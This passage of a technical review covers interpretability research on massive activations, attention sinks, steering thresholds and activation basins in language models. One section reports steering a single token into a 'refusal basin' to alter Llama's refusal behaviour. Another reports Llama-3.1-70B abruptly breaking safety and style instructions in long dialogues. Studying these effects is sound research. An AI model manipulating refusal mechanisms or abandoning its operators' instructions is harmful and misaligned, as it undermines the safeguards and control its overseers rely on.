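In 2024 Mingjie Sun and colleagues tested how removing massive activations affects a trained model. They ran Llama-2-7B up to layer 2, overwrote the massive values once, and ran the remaining layers as usual. They measured the effect on perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

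Setting the massive values to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and lowered average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no such effect. Replacing each massive value with its average over 100 other passages brought perplexity back to 5.47 and accuracy to 68.94%. Llama-2-13B showed the same pattern.

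A value can carry information about the current text to later layers only if it varies between texts. Replacing the value with its mean removes this variation but keeps its typical size. The predictions stayed the same after the replacement, so the model was not using the variation. The value is like a circuit's supply voltage, which the circuit needs to run but whose level carries no information about what the circuit is computing.

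The experiment has two limits. It changes the size of the spikes but leaves them on the same tokens, so any information carried by their location remains. Perplexity averaged over long passages could also hide rare cases in which the size matters.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. Replacing the values with their mean was harmless almost everywhere, but the effect of zeroing them varied enormously, as these perplexities on Wikipedia text show:

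| Model | Unchanged | Spikes set to zero | Spikes set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | about 26 million | 4.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Some models barely depend on their massive activations. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which ones, though ablation tended to do more harm to models whose spikes rise quickly, stay level and then fall quickly. In Falcon-2-11B, whose largest activations grow in several steps, ablation raised perplexity only from 4.91 to 5.28.

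The constancy of the spike token's vector may even hurt performance. Shi and colleagues made the vector less rigid and found that performance improved on several tasks.

### Training models without spikes or without sinks

If removing the spikes from a trained model damages it, that shows only that the model has come to depend on them, because its later layers learned their weights with the spikes present. To test whether a model needs spikes at all, Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the training setup at a time. They recorded the largest activation and the sink ratio, which is the share of attention heads that put more than a set fraction of their attention on the first token.

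| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalising only queries and keys at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |

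The three normalisation changes remove most or all of the spike but keep the sinks. Extra normalisation limits each block's output, so no block can add thousands to the residual stream in one step. DynamicTanh squashes each number separately, so one enormous channel can no longer shrink all the others. The DynamicTanh model had the highest sink ratio in the table and still used the first token as its sink, through some mechanism that did not depend on a spike.

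The last two rows show the reverse. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained the model only on predictions that had at least 1,024 tokens of context, most sinks vanished and the spikes grew about tenfold. They propose that sinks mainly serve heads that specialise in nearby words. Such a head can ignore distant text by putting its spare attention on the first token, which helps mostly when training includes short contexts.

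None of these changes made the model much worse. Perplexity in the table ranges from 9.8 to 10.1, a difference of 0.03 in training loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) against a baseline of 2.31. Shrinking each head from 128 dimensions to 8 cut the sink ratio to 4.1% and the largest activation to 291, but it raised perplexity to 11.3, an increase in loss of 0.11.

Spike size and sink strength can also move in opposite directions. Without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the largest activation rose to 12,275 while the sink ratio fell to 33.8%. Doubling the training data raised the sink ratio to 63.3% and lowered the largest activation to 1,848. Extra spike size makes little difference because normalisation caps the size of its output.

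### Why the spikes grow so large

If extra size makes so little difference, it is puzzling that spikes reach the thousands. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the answer in training. After each batch of text, the training algorithm works backwards from the loss and computes a gradient for every internal value, which measures how a small change in that value would change the loss. For the value vector v of token s in one head, the gradient is

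∇vₛ = Σₜ aₜₛ gₜ,

where aₜₛ is the attention that token t pays to token s and gₜ is the gradient of the head's output at t. The attention weights that carry values forward therefore also carry gradients back. If 2,000 later tokens each give half their attention to the first token, its value vector collects half of 2,000 gradients. If those all point the same way, the total is 1,000 times the gradient from a single position. Chen and colleagues call this concentration a gradient sink. Across several pretrained models and their own, the first token's gradient at the input to attention was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

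A large activation can protect earlier layers from this concentrated gradient. When a gradient passes back through normalisation, it shrinks roughly in proportion to the size of the vector being normalised, so a vector 100 times larger passes back about a hundredth as much.

If this account is right, weakening these gradients by other means should shrink the spikes and leave the sinks alone. To test this, Chen and colleagues multiplied each value vector by |v|²/(|v|² + C), where C is a learned constant. This reduces the gradient most for short value vectors, which sinks have. In a 300-million-parameter model, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. The first token's activations became much smaller, and the sinks remained. A 1-billion-parameter model behaved similarly.

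The multiplication also shortens the values, so the researchers trained another 300-million-parameter model in which they altered the gradients but not the forward computation. The spikes shrank in that model too. This is good evidence that gradient pressure helps cause the spikes, at least in small Llama-type models.

Spikes are probably not purely a response to sinks, because in the long-context models of Shangwen Sun and colleagues, the sinks mostly disappeared while the spikes grew. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that data, the optimiser and numerical precision may also contribute. If they are right about the main cause, the size of a spike largely reflects what happened during training, which would fit its independence from the current text.

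### Gated attention

If sinks form because a head cannot output nothing, then giving each head a way to switch itself off should remove them. Gated attention does this by multiplying the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's vector:

ỹₜ = σ(xₜW) ⊙ yₜ.

Here yₜ is the head's usual output at position t, xₜ is the vector at that position, W is a learned matrix, σ is the logistic function, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. When the gate is near 0, the gated output is also near 0, regardless of where the head attends.

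Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about the effect of a gate. Rizwan and colleagues found that a gate halved the largest activation but barely weakened the sink. Kim, Shin and Park, in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, found that a gate sharply reduced both the largest activation and the sink in a model with the Pythia-410M architecture. The table lists their results beside those of two larger experiments. The sink figures are average attention to the first token, except for the 7-billion-parameter model, where they are the sink ratio.

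| Study | Parameters | Sink, without and with gate | Largest activation, without and with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizwan and colleagues | about 1 million | 31.6%, 26.1% | 74.9, 36.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | 410 million | 8.4%, 1.3% | 320, 67.4 |
| Shangwen Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | 46.0%, 4.5% | 3,818, 202 |
| *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* | 15 billion | 46.7%, 4.8% | about 1,053, about 94 |

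Differences in scale and training more likely explain the disagreement than the position of the gate, since both studies put it on the output of attention. The pilot by Rizwan and colleagues ran for 1,500 steps on a laptop, and its gates never learned to close, averaging 0.686 against 0.116 in the 15-billion-parameter model. Three ungated runs that differed only in their random seed had sinks of 8.9%, 40.5% and 45.5%, so a drop from 31.6% to 26.1% could easily be chance. Rizwan and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive. Their ungated model never reached the usual cutoff of 100 for a massive activation, so the pilot is a weak test of whether gating removes spikes.

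To reduce attention sinks, each head evidently needs its own gate value, and that value has to depend on the current context. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues used a single gate value per token, shared by all heads, the largest activation fell to 316 but the sink ratio stayed at 31.2%. With gates that did not depend on the current context, the ratio stayed between 31% and 44%.

Kim and colleagues suggest why a gate can shrink the spikes even where the sinks remain. The gate multiplies the gradients in the backward pass as well as the output in the forward pass, so a nearly closed gate weakens the gradient sink without changing attention. They checked this in a trained model by holding the attention weights and incoming gradients fixed and recomputing the first token's gradient with and without the gate. The gate strongly reduced that gradient in every layer.

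### Do sinks carry information about the content?

Some sinks vary in strength, even though the evidence indicates that spikes are constant. The head that responds to apostrophes attends to the first token until an apostrophe appears and then attends to that instead, so its sink weakens when a match appears. With one sink and one matching token, softmax gives the match a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ᴰ), where D is the match's score minus the sink's. This is the logistic function again, so attention can switch abruptly from the sink to the match even if the match's score rises steadily. This switch happens in one head and may have little to do with the model's eventual answer.

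Some researchers argue that sinks do more than absorb spare attention. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the value vectors of sink tokens point against those of meaningful tokens. After an experiment that zeroed the first token's value vectors in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the paper concludes that sinks actively cancel the noise from weak attention. In models that process sound and video, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that removing the dominant dimensions of the sink's keys reduced performance. Both results show that sinks have a function. But like setting the spikes to zero, these interventions do not distinguish a useful constant from a signal about the input, which would require a comparison with the mean.

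Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, make a better case that sinks carry content. They studied sinks that form later in the text and depend on what it contains. In an early layer of Phi-3 Medium, one head had two such sinks, and its output added a shared component to all the tokens that attended to the same sink. The tokens still clustered by sink in layer 17. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model uses these shared components as tags to separate segments of a prompt, such as worked examples. When they compressed the model with a method that destroyed some of the sinks, its accuracy no longer improved as they added examples, although compression also changes much else in the model. They accept that the first-token sink may be only a bias or an off switch, but the later sinks seem to carry information about how the text divides into parts.

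The result closest to a warning signal comes from Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They computed the average attention each token received from later tokens and kept the highest few scores in each head. They then trained a logistic classifier on these scores to separate hallucinated answers, which are fluent but false or unsupported, from correct ones. They tested it with four models on seven sets of questions. Given one hallucinated and one correct answer drawn at random, the classifier ranked the hallucinated one as more suspect 76% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. It beat the other attention-based detectors in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and question set, usually by less than 2%.

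This is solid evidence that attention patterns differ between right and wrong answers, but weaker evidence about sinks in the strict sense. The highest-scoring token was almost always in the prompt and was usually the start-of-text token. Detection improved markedly when Binkowski and colleagues added the next few highest-scoring tokens, many of which were in the answer, especially for mathematics problems. Their score counts any token that later tokens attend to heavily, so it could include an intermediate result the model later uses. The most informative tokens also tended to coincide with unusually large attention outputs, whereas a typical sink contributes little. Binkowski and colleagues describe the signal as correlational and propose altering the sinks to test whether they cause hallucinations.

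In its present form, the method also could not show when a model commits to an answer. Each token's score is an average over all the tokens that follow it, so the classifier needs the finished answer and gives one result for the whole. A model may commit to a correct answer as firmly as to a false one. To detect when it commits, researchers would have to track sink strength from token to token and compare it with the point at which the model's answer stops changing.

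## Perturbation experiments: stable regions and steering thresholds

Massive activations hardly vary with the question, so they cannot indicate which of two answers the model will give. To find thresholds that depend on content, researchers change an activation in small, even steps and record how the output responds. This is the most direct form of the steepness test, and it can include activations that no ordinary text would produce.

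### Moving from one prompt to another

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used pairs of prompts that differ only in their last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The experiment has four steps:

1. Run both prompts and save the residual stream at the last position after the first layer. Call the two vectors A and B.
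2. Compute the blend A + t(B − A) for 50 evenly spaced values of t from 0 to 1.
3. Run the first prompt again with each blend in place of A, and record the residual stream after the last layer.
4. Plot how far this final vector has moved from its original value, as a fraction of the distance at t = 1.

In Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, the output barely changed at first, then changed sharply over a short stretch, then barely changed again. If the layers had responded evenly, the plot would have been a straight line. Janiak and colleagues call the areas of little change "stable regions"; other researchers call them "activation plateaus". When the prompts' last words were close in meaning, such as "mist" and "dust" after "a cloud of", the line was nearly straight, which suggests that both prompts lay in one region.

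The researchers then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The typical curve was nearly straight in untrained models and became steeper with training and with model size. Results were similar in several other model families, though not in Gemma.

Softmax cannot cause these jumps, because the distance is measured before softmax is applied. For the three dissimilar pairs plotted, the difference between the logits of the two competing next words also jumped. The geometry of the blend contributes a little. Halfway between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the blend is shorter than either, so after normalisation its direction turns twice as fast there as at the ends. A factor of two is far too small to produce a plateau, and later experiments avoid this effect by rotating the vector at constant length.

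The step also involves many units. Hundreds or thousands of gate values in the last layer changed sign between the two ends of a blend that crossed a single boundary.

### How many small bends make a step

In GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model with 36 layers, plateaus form gradually. Each layer flattens them slightly and steepens the boundary between them, and the effect is stronger when more layers lie between the altered activation and the measurement. The feed-forward blocks cause most of this effect. Holding their outputs at an average over all the blends removes the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs at their average changes little. A version of the model without normalisation gives almost the same curves.

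A toy calculation shows how weak nonlinearities can add up across layers. Let x be the position between two prompts, from 0 to 1, and suppose every layer changes x to 3x² − 2x³. This curve is only mildly S-shaped, with a maximum slope of 1.5.

| Layers passed | Starting at 0.40 | Starting at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
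| 5 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Two inputs that start close together but on opposite sides of the midpoint end up near opposite ends of the range after five layers, although no single layer has a sharp threshold. Inputs that start on the same side, such as 0.1 and 0.2, move closer together.

Perturbation experiments give better evidence of amplification than massive activations do. Massive activations persist because the residual stream keeps whatever a layer adds, whereas in perturbation experiments later layers enlarge some differences and shrink others. However, the evidence on how this growth builds up comes mainly from one old model, and the growth can continue only through the remaining layers.

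### Error correction and the plateau-breaking angle

Plateaus could be a by-product of error correction. Language models probably represent more features (properties such as "female" or "written in French") than they have channels, which is called superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so each active feature produces a small false signal along many others. To compute with these features, a network has to suppress the small false signals while responding to real ones, which amounts to a soft threshold for each feature.

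If so, a model should be more sensitive to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally large push split between two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) by rotating an activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction and measuring the change at the second-to-last layer. They define the *plateau-breaking angle* as the smallest rotation at which that change exceeds a set threshold, usually half the smaller of the two maximum responses to the pure directions. The angle depends on this threshold, but halving or doubling the threshold did not change their conclusions.

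Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for two pure directions, and let φ set the mixture, from 0° for all of the first to 90° for all of the second. They fitted the angle α for each mixture with

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

If p = 2, only the overall size of the push matters, once each direction is scaled by its sensitivity. If p is larger, a mixture of directions needs a stronger push than a single direction. As p grows without limit, the directions' thresholds become independent.

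The candidate features came from three sources. Contrastive directions are steering vectors of the usual kind, made here from matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO searches for directions that have a large effect on later layers, and a sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to break activations into interpretable parts. Results for Gemma-2-9B were:

| Direction | Mean p | 95% interval |
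|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The contrastive result held in five other models, but the effect is small. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula gives sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin α₁. At the median contrastive value of p = 2.3, the mixture needs a sine only about 5% larger than a pure direction does, compared with 41% larger if the thresholds were fully independent. The true effect may be stronger, because the candidate directions probably match the model's features imperfectly. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and fell towards 2 as the directions were rotated away from them.

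Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also warn that an exponent above 2 does not identify a feature, because their preliminary searches for directions with the highest p turned up some that did not otherwise behave like features. Plateaus might also come from general robustness, or from a tendency to return unusual activations to the region that normal text occupies, rather than from correction of individual features.

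Later layers can undo an intervention. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tried to change how happy or sad Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rated a story by steering along the weights of a linear probe. Steering a single layer had no effect because later layers cancelled the change, so the researchers had to steer seven layers at once. Steering along the difference between average activations worked at a single layer. Later layers therefore do not always preserve a change along a direction from which a probe can read a property.

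### Basins around natural activations

A basin is a region into which later layers draw nearby activations. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for basins by following circular paths through activation space. Starting from an activation x, they choose a perpendicular direction u of length 1 and compute

γ(θ) = |x| · (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ),

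where x̂ is x scaled to length 1. At θ = 0° this is the original activation, at 180° it is the exact opposite, and its length never changes. They pass every point on the circle through a block of layers, which turns the circle into another closed loop, and take two measurements:

- Speed is how far the output moves for a small change in θ. Low speed means that the layers pack neighbouring activations together compared with other parts of the circle, and high speed means that they spread them apart.
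- Norm growth is the length of the output divided by the length of the input.

Natural activations, taken from ordinary text, lie in a valley of low speed, with peaks roughly 90° away on either side. Synthetic activations with similar statistics also lie in such a valley. But on a circle that passes through two natural activations, each usually has its own valley, with a ridge between them that the paper calls a velocity barrier. Two synthetic activations on such a circle generally share a single valley.

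Finlayson and colleagues made three kinds of synthetic activation. The crudest point in random directions and resemble natural activations only in length. The other two are closer imitations: "Gaussian" ones are random draws with the same average and covariances as natural activations, and "shuffled" ones mix channel values from different natural activations. The researchers used the height of the barrier to tell natural pairs from pairs of these closer imitations and reported the AUROC, the probability that a random natural pair scores higher than a random synthetic pair. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar test used the norm growth of single activations:

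| Model | Barrier, natural vs Gaussian | Barrier, natural vs shuffled | Norm growth, natural vs Gaussian: best layer | Same: worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.963 | 0.980 | 0.983 | 0.555 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.984 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.618 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 0.986 | 0.965 | 0.478 |

The barrier is strong evidence that layers treat natural activations differently from synthetic ones, even those that closely match their statistics. Norm growth distinguishes the two well only at some depths. The norms of natural activations usually grow a little from layer to layer, while those of synthetic activations often shrink, which requires a layer to add a vector that points against the existing one. Synthetic activations inserted into Llama gradually approached the natural growth rate over later layers. The paper interprets this as error correction returning them to a natural region.

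"Attracting" slightly overstates what these measurements show. Speed is relative, so a valley shows only that the layers spread activations less there than elsewhere on the circle. Evidence of attraction in the strict sense would have to show nearby activations converging. A barrier also does not indicate a decision, since most pairs of tokens drawn at random from unrelated documents have one between them. Connecting basins with behaviour requires a path that follows a direction with a known meaning.

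### The refusal basin

Finlayson and colleagues studied refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model trained to turn down harmful requests. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, both taken at the token that ends the user's message. They then mapped how much the layers stretched the space around each token of the model's responses, using the refusal direction as one axis.

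For the benign question "Why is the sky blue?", each response token lay in a basin, and many of the maps showed a second, shallower basin in the direction of refusal. For "How do I poison someone?", which the model refused, many maps showed the tokens in the refusal basin and a shallower basin in the direction of compliance.

The researchers then repeated the benign question and moved the activation of only the first response token into the refusal basin, to the point of lowest speed along the refusal direction. The model refused to explain why the sky is blue. They did not steer any later token, yet most of the later activations also lay in the refusal basins. Refusal steering normally uses a weaker push at every token of the request and response. Here, one stronger push at a single position had the same effect. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes a similar method, Prefix Steering,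 which applies a constant push over the first few positions and none afterwards.

This passes the causal test and the weaker, persistence version of the third test, but the refusal may last for a reason other than the basin. Once a response opens with an apology or a refusal, that text becomes part of the input and makes further refusal likely, whatever the shape of activation space. A useful control would be to write the same opening words into an unsteered response and compare what follows. Another would be to stop the push just short of the boundary. The evidence is also limited to maps for example prompts, with no count of how often the method works.

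*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) reports that intervening at layer 20 on any single generation step turned correct runs into hallucinated ones 58% to 67% of the time. Intervening to correct hallucinated runs worked at most 29.2% of the time, when it targeted the first step, against a baseline of 10.4%. The paper concludes that hallucination has a wide, stable basin and correctness a fragile one. A simpler explanation is that a question has many wrong answers and few right ones, so a disturbance is more likely to spoil a correct answer than to repair a false one.

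Finlayson and colleagues' best quantitative test of basins concerns language. Adding the difference between the average Chinese and average English activations at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 often makes the next token Chinese. The researchers predicted that steering fails when the push undershoots or overshoots the Chinese basin. They therefore set the strength separately for each activation, so that it landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin, and compared this with the best single strength for all activations. The table gives the share of most likely next tokens that were Chinese or clearly not Chinese, with ambiguous tokens such as punctuation left out of both:

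| Method | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Other web text: Chinese | Other web text: not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed strength | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Aim for the basin | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token, chosen with hindsight | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Aiming for the basin reduced the number of non-Chinese tokens on both kinds of text. The paper's headline figure, a 19% relative reduction, matches the result on web text; on Wikipedia the reduction was about 6%. The gain shows that the basin's position contains some information about how strong a push each activation needs. On Wikipedia, though, the method achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

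### Belief dynamics: examples and steering on one scale

Bigelow and colleagues account for sudden changes in behaviour without basins. Their belief-dynamics model, the sum that fitted the persona experiments, treats the log-odds of a persona's answer as a belief in the sense of Bayesian statistics. Steering changes the prior, meaning the belief before any evidence, and each worked example in the prompt adds evidence:

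log-odds = a·m + b + γN¹⁻ᵅ.

For steering strength m and N examples, b is the starting log-odds, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and α determine how the examples add up, with each counting less than the one before. (This α is unrelated to the plateau-breaking angle.) The behaviour crosses over when the log-odds reach zero, at a number of examples N* given by

(N*)¹⁻ᵅ = −(a·m + b)/γ.

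With the made-up constants a = 1.5, b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, the right-hand side without steering is 6/1.5 = 4, so the square root of N* is 4 and the crossover comes at 16 examples. One unit of steering reduces the right-hand side to 4.5/1.5 = 3, which moves the crossover to 9 examples. One unit in the opposite direction moves the crossover to 25 examples.

With 12 examples in the prompt, the unsteered log-odds are about −0.8, and the persona's answer has a probability of 31%. One unit of steering raises the log-odds to 0.7 and the probability to 67%. This changes the most likely answer, although steering adds the same 1.5 to the log-odds as it would from any other starting point.

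The correlation between predicted and observed crossovers was 0.97 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Llama, the rule holds only within roughly ±3 units of steering for three of the personas and ±1.5 for the other two. Outside these ranges, the answers drift towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt.

The good fit does not rule out a sharper step in individual cases. For each number of examples, Bigelow and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities over 100 randomly chosen sequences of examples and fitted the averages. If the answer flipped in a single jump in every sequence, but at 8 examples in some and at 12 or 20 in others, the average would still rise smoothly. The two-peak test looks at individual cases for this reason.

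### Where the two explanations part

Basins require the layers between the intervention and the output to respond nonlinearly, amplifying some changes and suppressing others. In the belief-dynamics model, behaviour can flip without this nonlinearity, because the logistic readout is enough to produce the flip if steering moves the logits at a steady rate.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that the probability of the steered concept rises along an S-shaped curve in a simplified model that has no layers after the steered vector, only a linear map to the logits and a softmax. They also measured how often a concept appeared in the responses of real models at different steering strengths and found mostly S-shaped curves. Because the curve arises even without later layers, an S-shaped plot of behaviour against steering strength is no evidence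 for basins.

Even a flat stretch in the log-odds can have a cause other than a basin. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that when steering becomes very strong, normalisation removes almost everything except the steering vector, so the output stops changing and no longer depends on the prompt. Any transformer with normalisation should therefore show a plateau at extreme strength. Small pushes near the unsteered activation are more informative, because they should have little effect if the activation lies in a basin.

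Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, come close to making the measurement that would decide the matter. They gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B pairs of prewritten answers, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite, and plotted the log-odds between them against steering strength. The log-odds rose almost linearly under weak steering, then the curve bent and levelled off. This supports the additive account, since a basin should produce a flat stretch around zero steering. They attribute the later bend to strong steering pushing activations away from the region that normal text occupies. The formula based on this explanation fits well, with R² (the share of variation explained) mostly above 0.95, but it has nine adjustable constants for each curve, so the close fit is only weak evidence for the explanation.

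Janiak and colleagues found that the logit difference itself jumped, which favours nonlinear layers as the explanation. Their experiments differ from those of Xu and colleagues in ways that could explain the conflicting results. Janiak and colleagues changed activations after the first layer, leaving nearly the whole network to sharpen the step, while Xu and colleagues steered at layer 14 or 20. Janiak and colleagues also moved between the activations of two particular prompts, whereas steering follows a general direction that may cross a boundary at a different strength for each prompt, so pooling prompts could hide individual jumps.

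A decisive experiment would test one prompt at a time, rotating its activation towards the steering direction in small steps while keeping its length constant. Each step would record the difference between the two answers' logits and how fast the later layers' output changes. If only the readout is responsible, the logit difference should follow a smooth sine curve through the crossover. If there are basins, it should barely change at first, jump where the output changes fastest, and then level off.

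Two further checks would help distinguish basins from steady addition of evidence. If there are basins, the jump should be sharper when more layers follow the intervention, whereas a purely linear path to the logits should give the same shape at any depth. Basins should also split the logit differences into two groups across many prompts near the crossover, while steady addition would produce one broad hump. The location of the crossover cannot distinguish the two accounts, because extra examples would reduce the steering needed under both, either by adding evidence or by moving the activation closer to the basin boundary.

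The additive model is the simpler account of moderate persona steering and fits the averages well. The layers themselves seem to produce a step when an early activation is moved from one natural activation towards another. The refusal basin falls somewhere between these cases, but the logit measurements needed to tell where are missing.

### Abrupt instruction violation in long dialogues

Abrupt changes may also occur during a conversation, without any steering. In an exploratory set of 26 dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 14 tested an instruction never to use contractions and 12 tested safety instructions. The model broke its instructions in 21 of the 26. In 20 of those 21, the change was sharp rather than gradual, and it happened most often around turn 10.

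This is weak evidence for an internal threshold. It comes from one model and a few runs, and nobody altered the activations to test for a cause. The dialogues were up to 50 turns long, but activations were recorded only every fifth turn up to turn 30, so they can't show what happened from one turn to the next. Variability also didn't rise before the break, though a rise would be expected before a fork between two states.

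The violation can also look abrupt just because it is defined as all-or-none. A reply either contains a contraction or does not, so even a slow rise in the log-odds of writing "don't" would appear as a clean break on the turn when the first one is written. That violation then stays in the prompt as an example of ignoring the instruction, which makes further violations more likely. This feedback through the text would amplify itself even without a basin inside the network. A researcher could test for it by replacing the first violation with a compliant sentence and checking whether the model returns to following its instructions.

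## Ambiguous-input experiments: the search for ignition

In most perturbation experiments, the researcher chooses where to push an activation partway through the network. In an ambiguous-input experiment, the researcher instead mixes two meanings at the input and observes whether the layers carry the mixture forward or settle on one meaning. This is the closest equivalent in language models to showing people a barely visible digit. A group at Anthropic ran the main experiment of this kind, looking specifically for ignition.

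### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model could put into words, whether or not it was about to. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to an activation would change what the model says now or later. Let hₜ be the residual stream at layer l and position t, and let z be the same stream at the end of the network. The derivative of one vector with respect to another is a matrix called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

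Jₗ = E[∂zₜ′ / ∂hₜ], for all t′ ≥ t.

To read an activation h, they multiply it by the averaged Jacobian Jₗ and then apply the model's usual last steps, which gives softmax(W · norm(Jₗh)), where W is the unembedding matrix. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say. Replacing Jₗ with the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, gives the logit lens. They use an average because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the activation's general tendency to make the model say a word with effects specific to that prompt.

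In one test, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the readings changed with depth from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven". They switched to the rest of "crookedly" only in the last few layers.

Each vocabulary entry has its own J-lens vector, a row of the matrix WJₗ. The *J-space* consists of positively weighted sums of a few of these vectors, usually at most 25. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than 10% of the variance, but it has a large causal effect on what the model reports, at least when the model is asked to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. When the researchers swapped the J-space part of one concept for that of another, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remaining part with equal strength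 had this effect in only 5%.

Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model. They call layers 38 to 92 the workspace because the lens readings there are coherent and do not yet show only the next word. Below layer 38 the readings are mostly noise. The noise could reflect the model itself or a failure of the lens, and statistics computed with the lens cannot distinguish between these explanations. The ambiguity experiment was partly an attempt to find the boundary at layer 38 without using the lens.

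### Two countries in one token

The experiment used sixteen pairs of country names, each a single token, and forty sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In place of the country's usual input vector, the researchers inserted the mixture

(1 − α)·e_B + α·e_A,

where e_A and e_B are the input vectors of the two countries. They raised α from 0 to 1 and recorded the residual stream at that position in every layer they sampled.

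Their main measure is the projection share, which locates an activation on the line between the two unmixed cases. If h(α) is the activation for a given mixture, the share is

s(α) = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|².

The value of s is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. A network that passed the mixture along unchanged would give s = α at every layer. The calculation does not use a softmax over the vocabulary, so a jump in s cannot come from the logistic function, which makes a steady change in log-odds look like a switch.

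In the early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed near 0 until α reached some value, then jumped to near 1 and stayed there. This value varied between trials, so Gurnee and colleagues aligned the trials at their switching points before averaging. Without this alignment, averaging the forty trials would have blurred their sharp switches into a gentle slope.

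In an appendix, the researchers measured sharpness by the width of the transition, which is the change in α needed to take the share from 10% to 90%. A proportional response has a width of 0.8. The measured width was large in the early layers, fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42, and then levelled off. The researchers measured it separately for the part of the activation along the two countries' J-lens vectors and for what remained after removing the top sixteen J-lens vectors. Both parts sharpened, but the J-lens part was somewhat sharper throughout and reached its minimum width earlier.

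The two-peak test used individual trials at the value of α where each pair was most ambiguous on average. In early layers, the shares clustered around 0.5. About halfway through the network, most J-space shares were near 0 or 1, while many shares outside the J-space were still near 0.5. By the middle of the workspace, the shares had two peaks both inside and outside the J-space, though the peaks were still clearer inside it.

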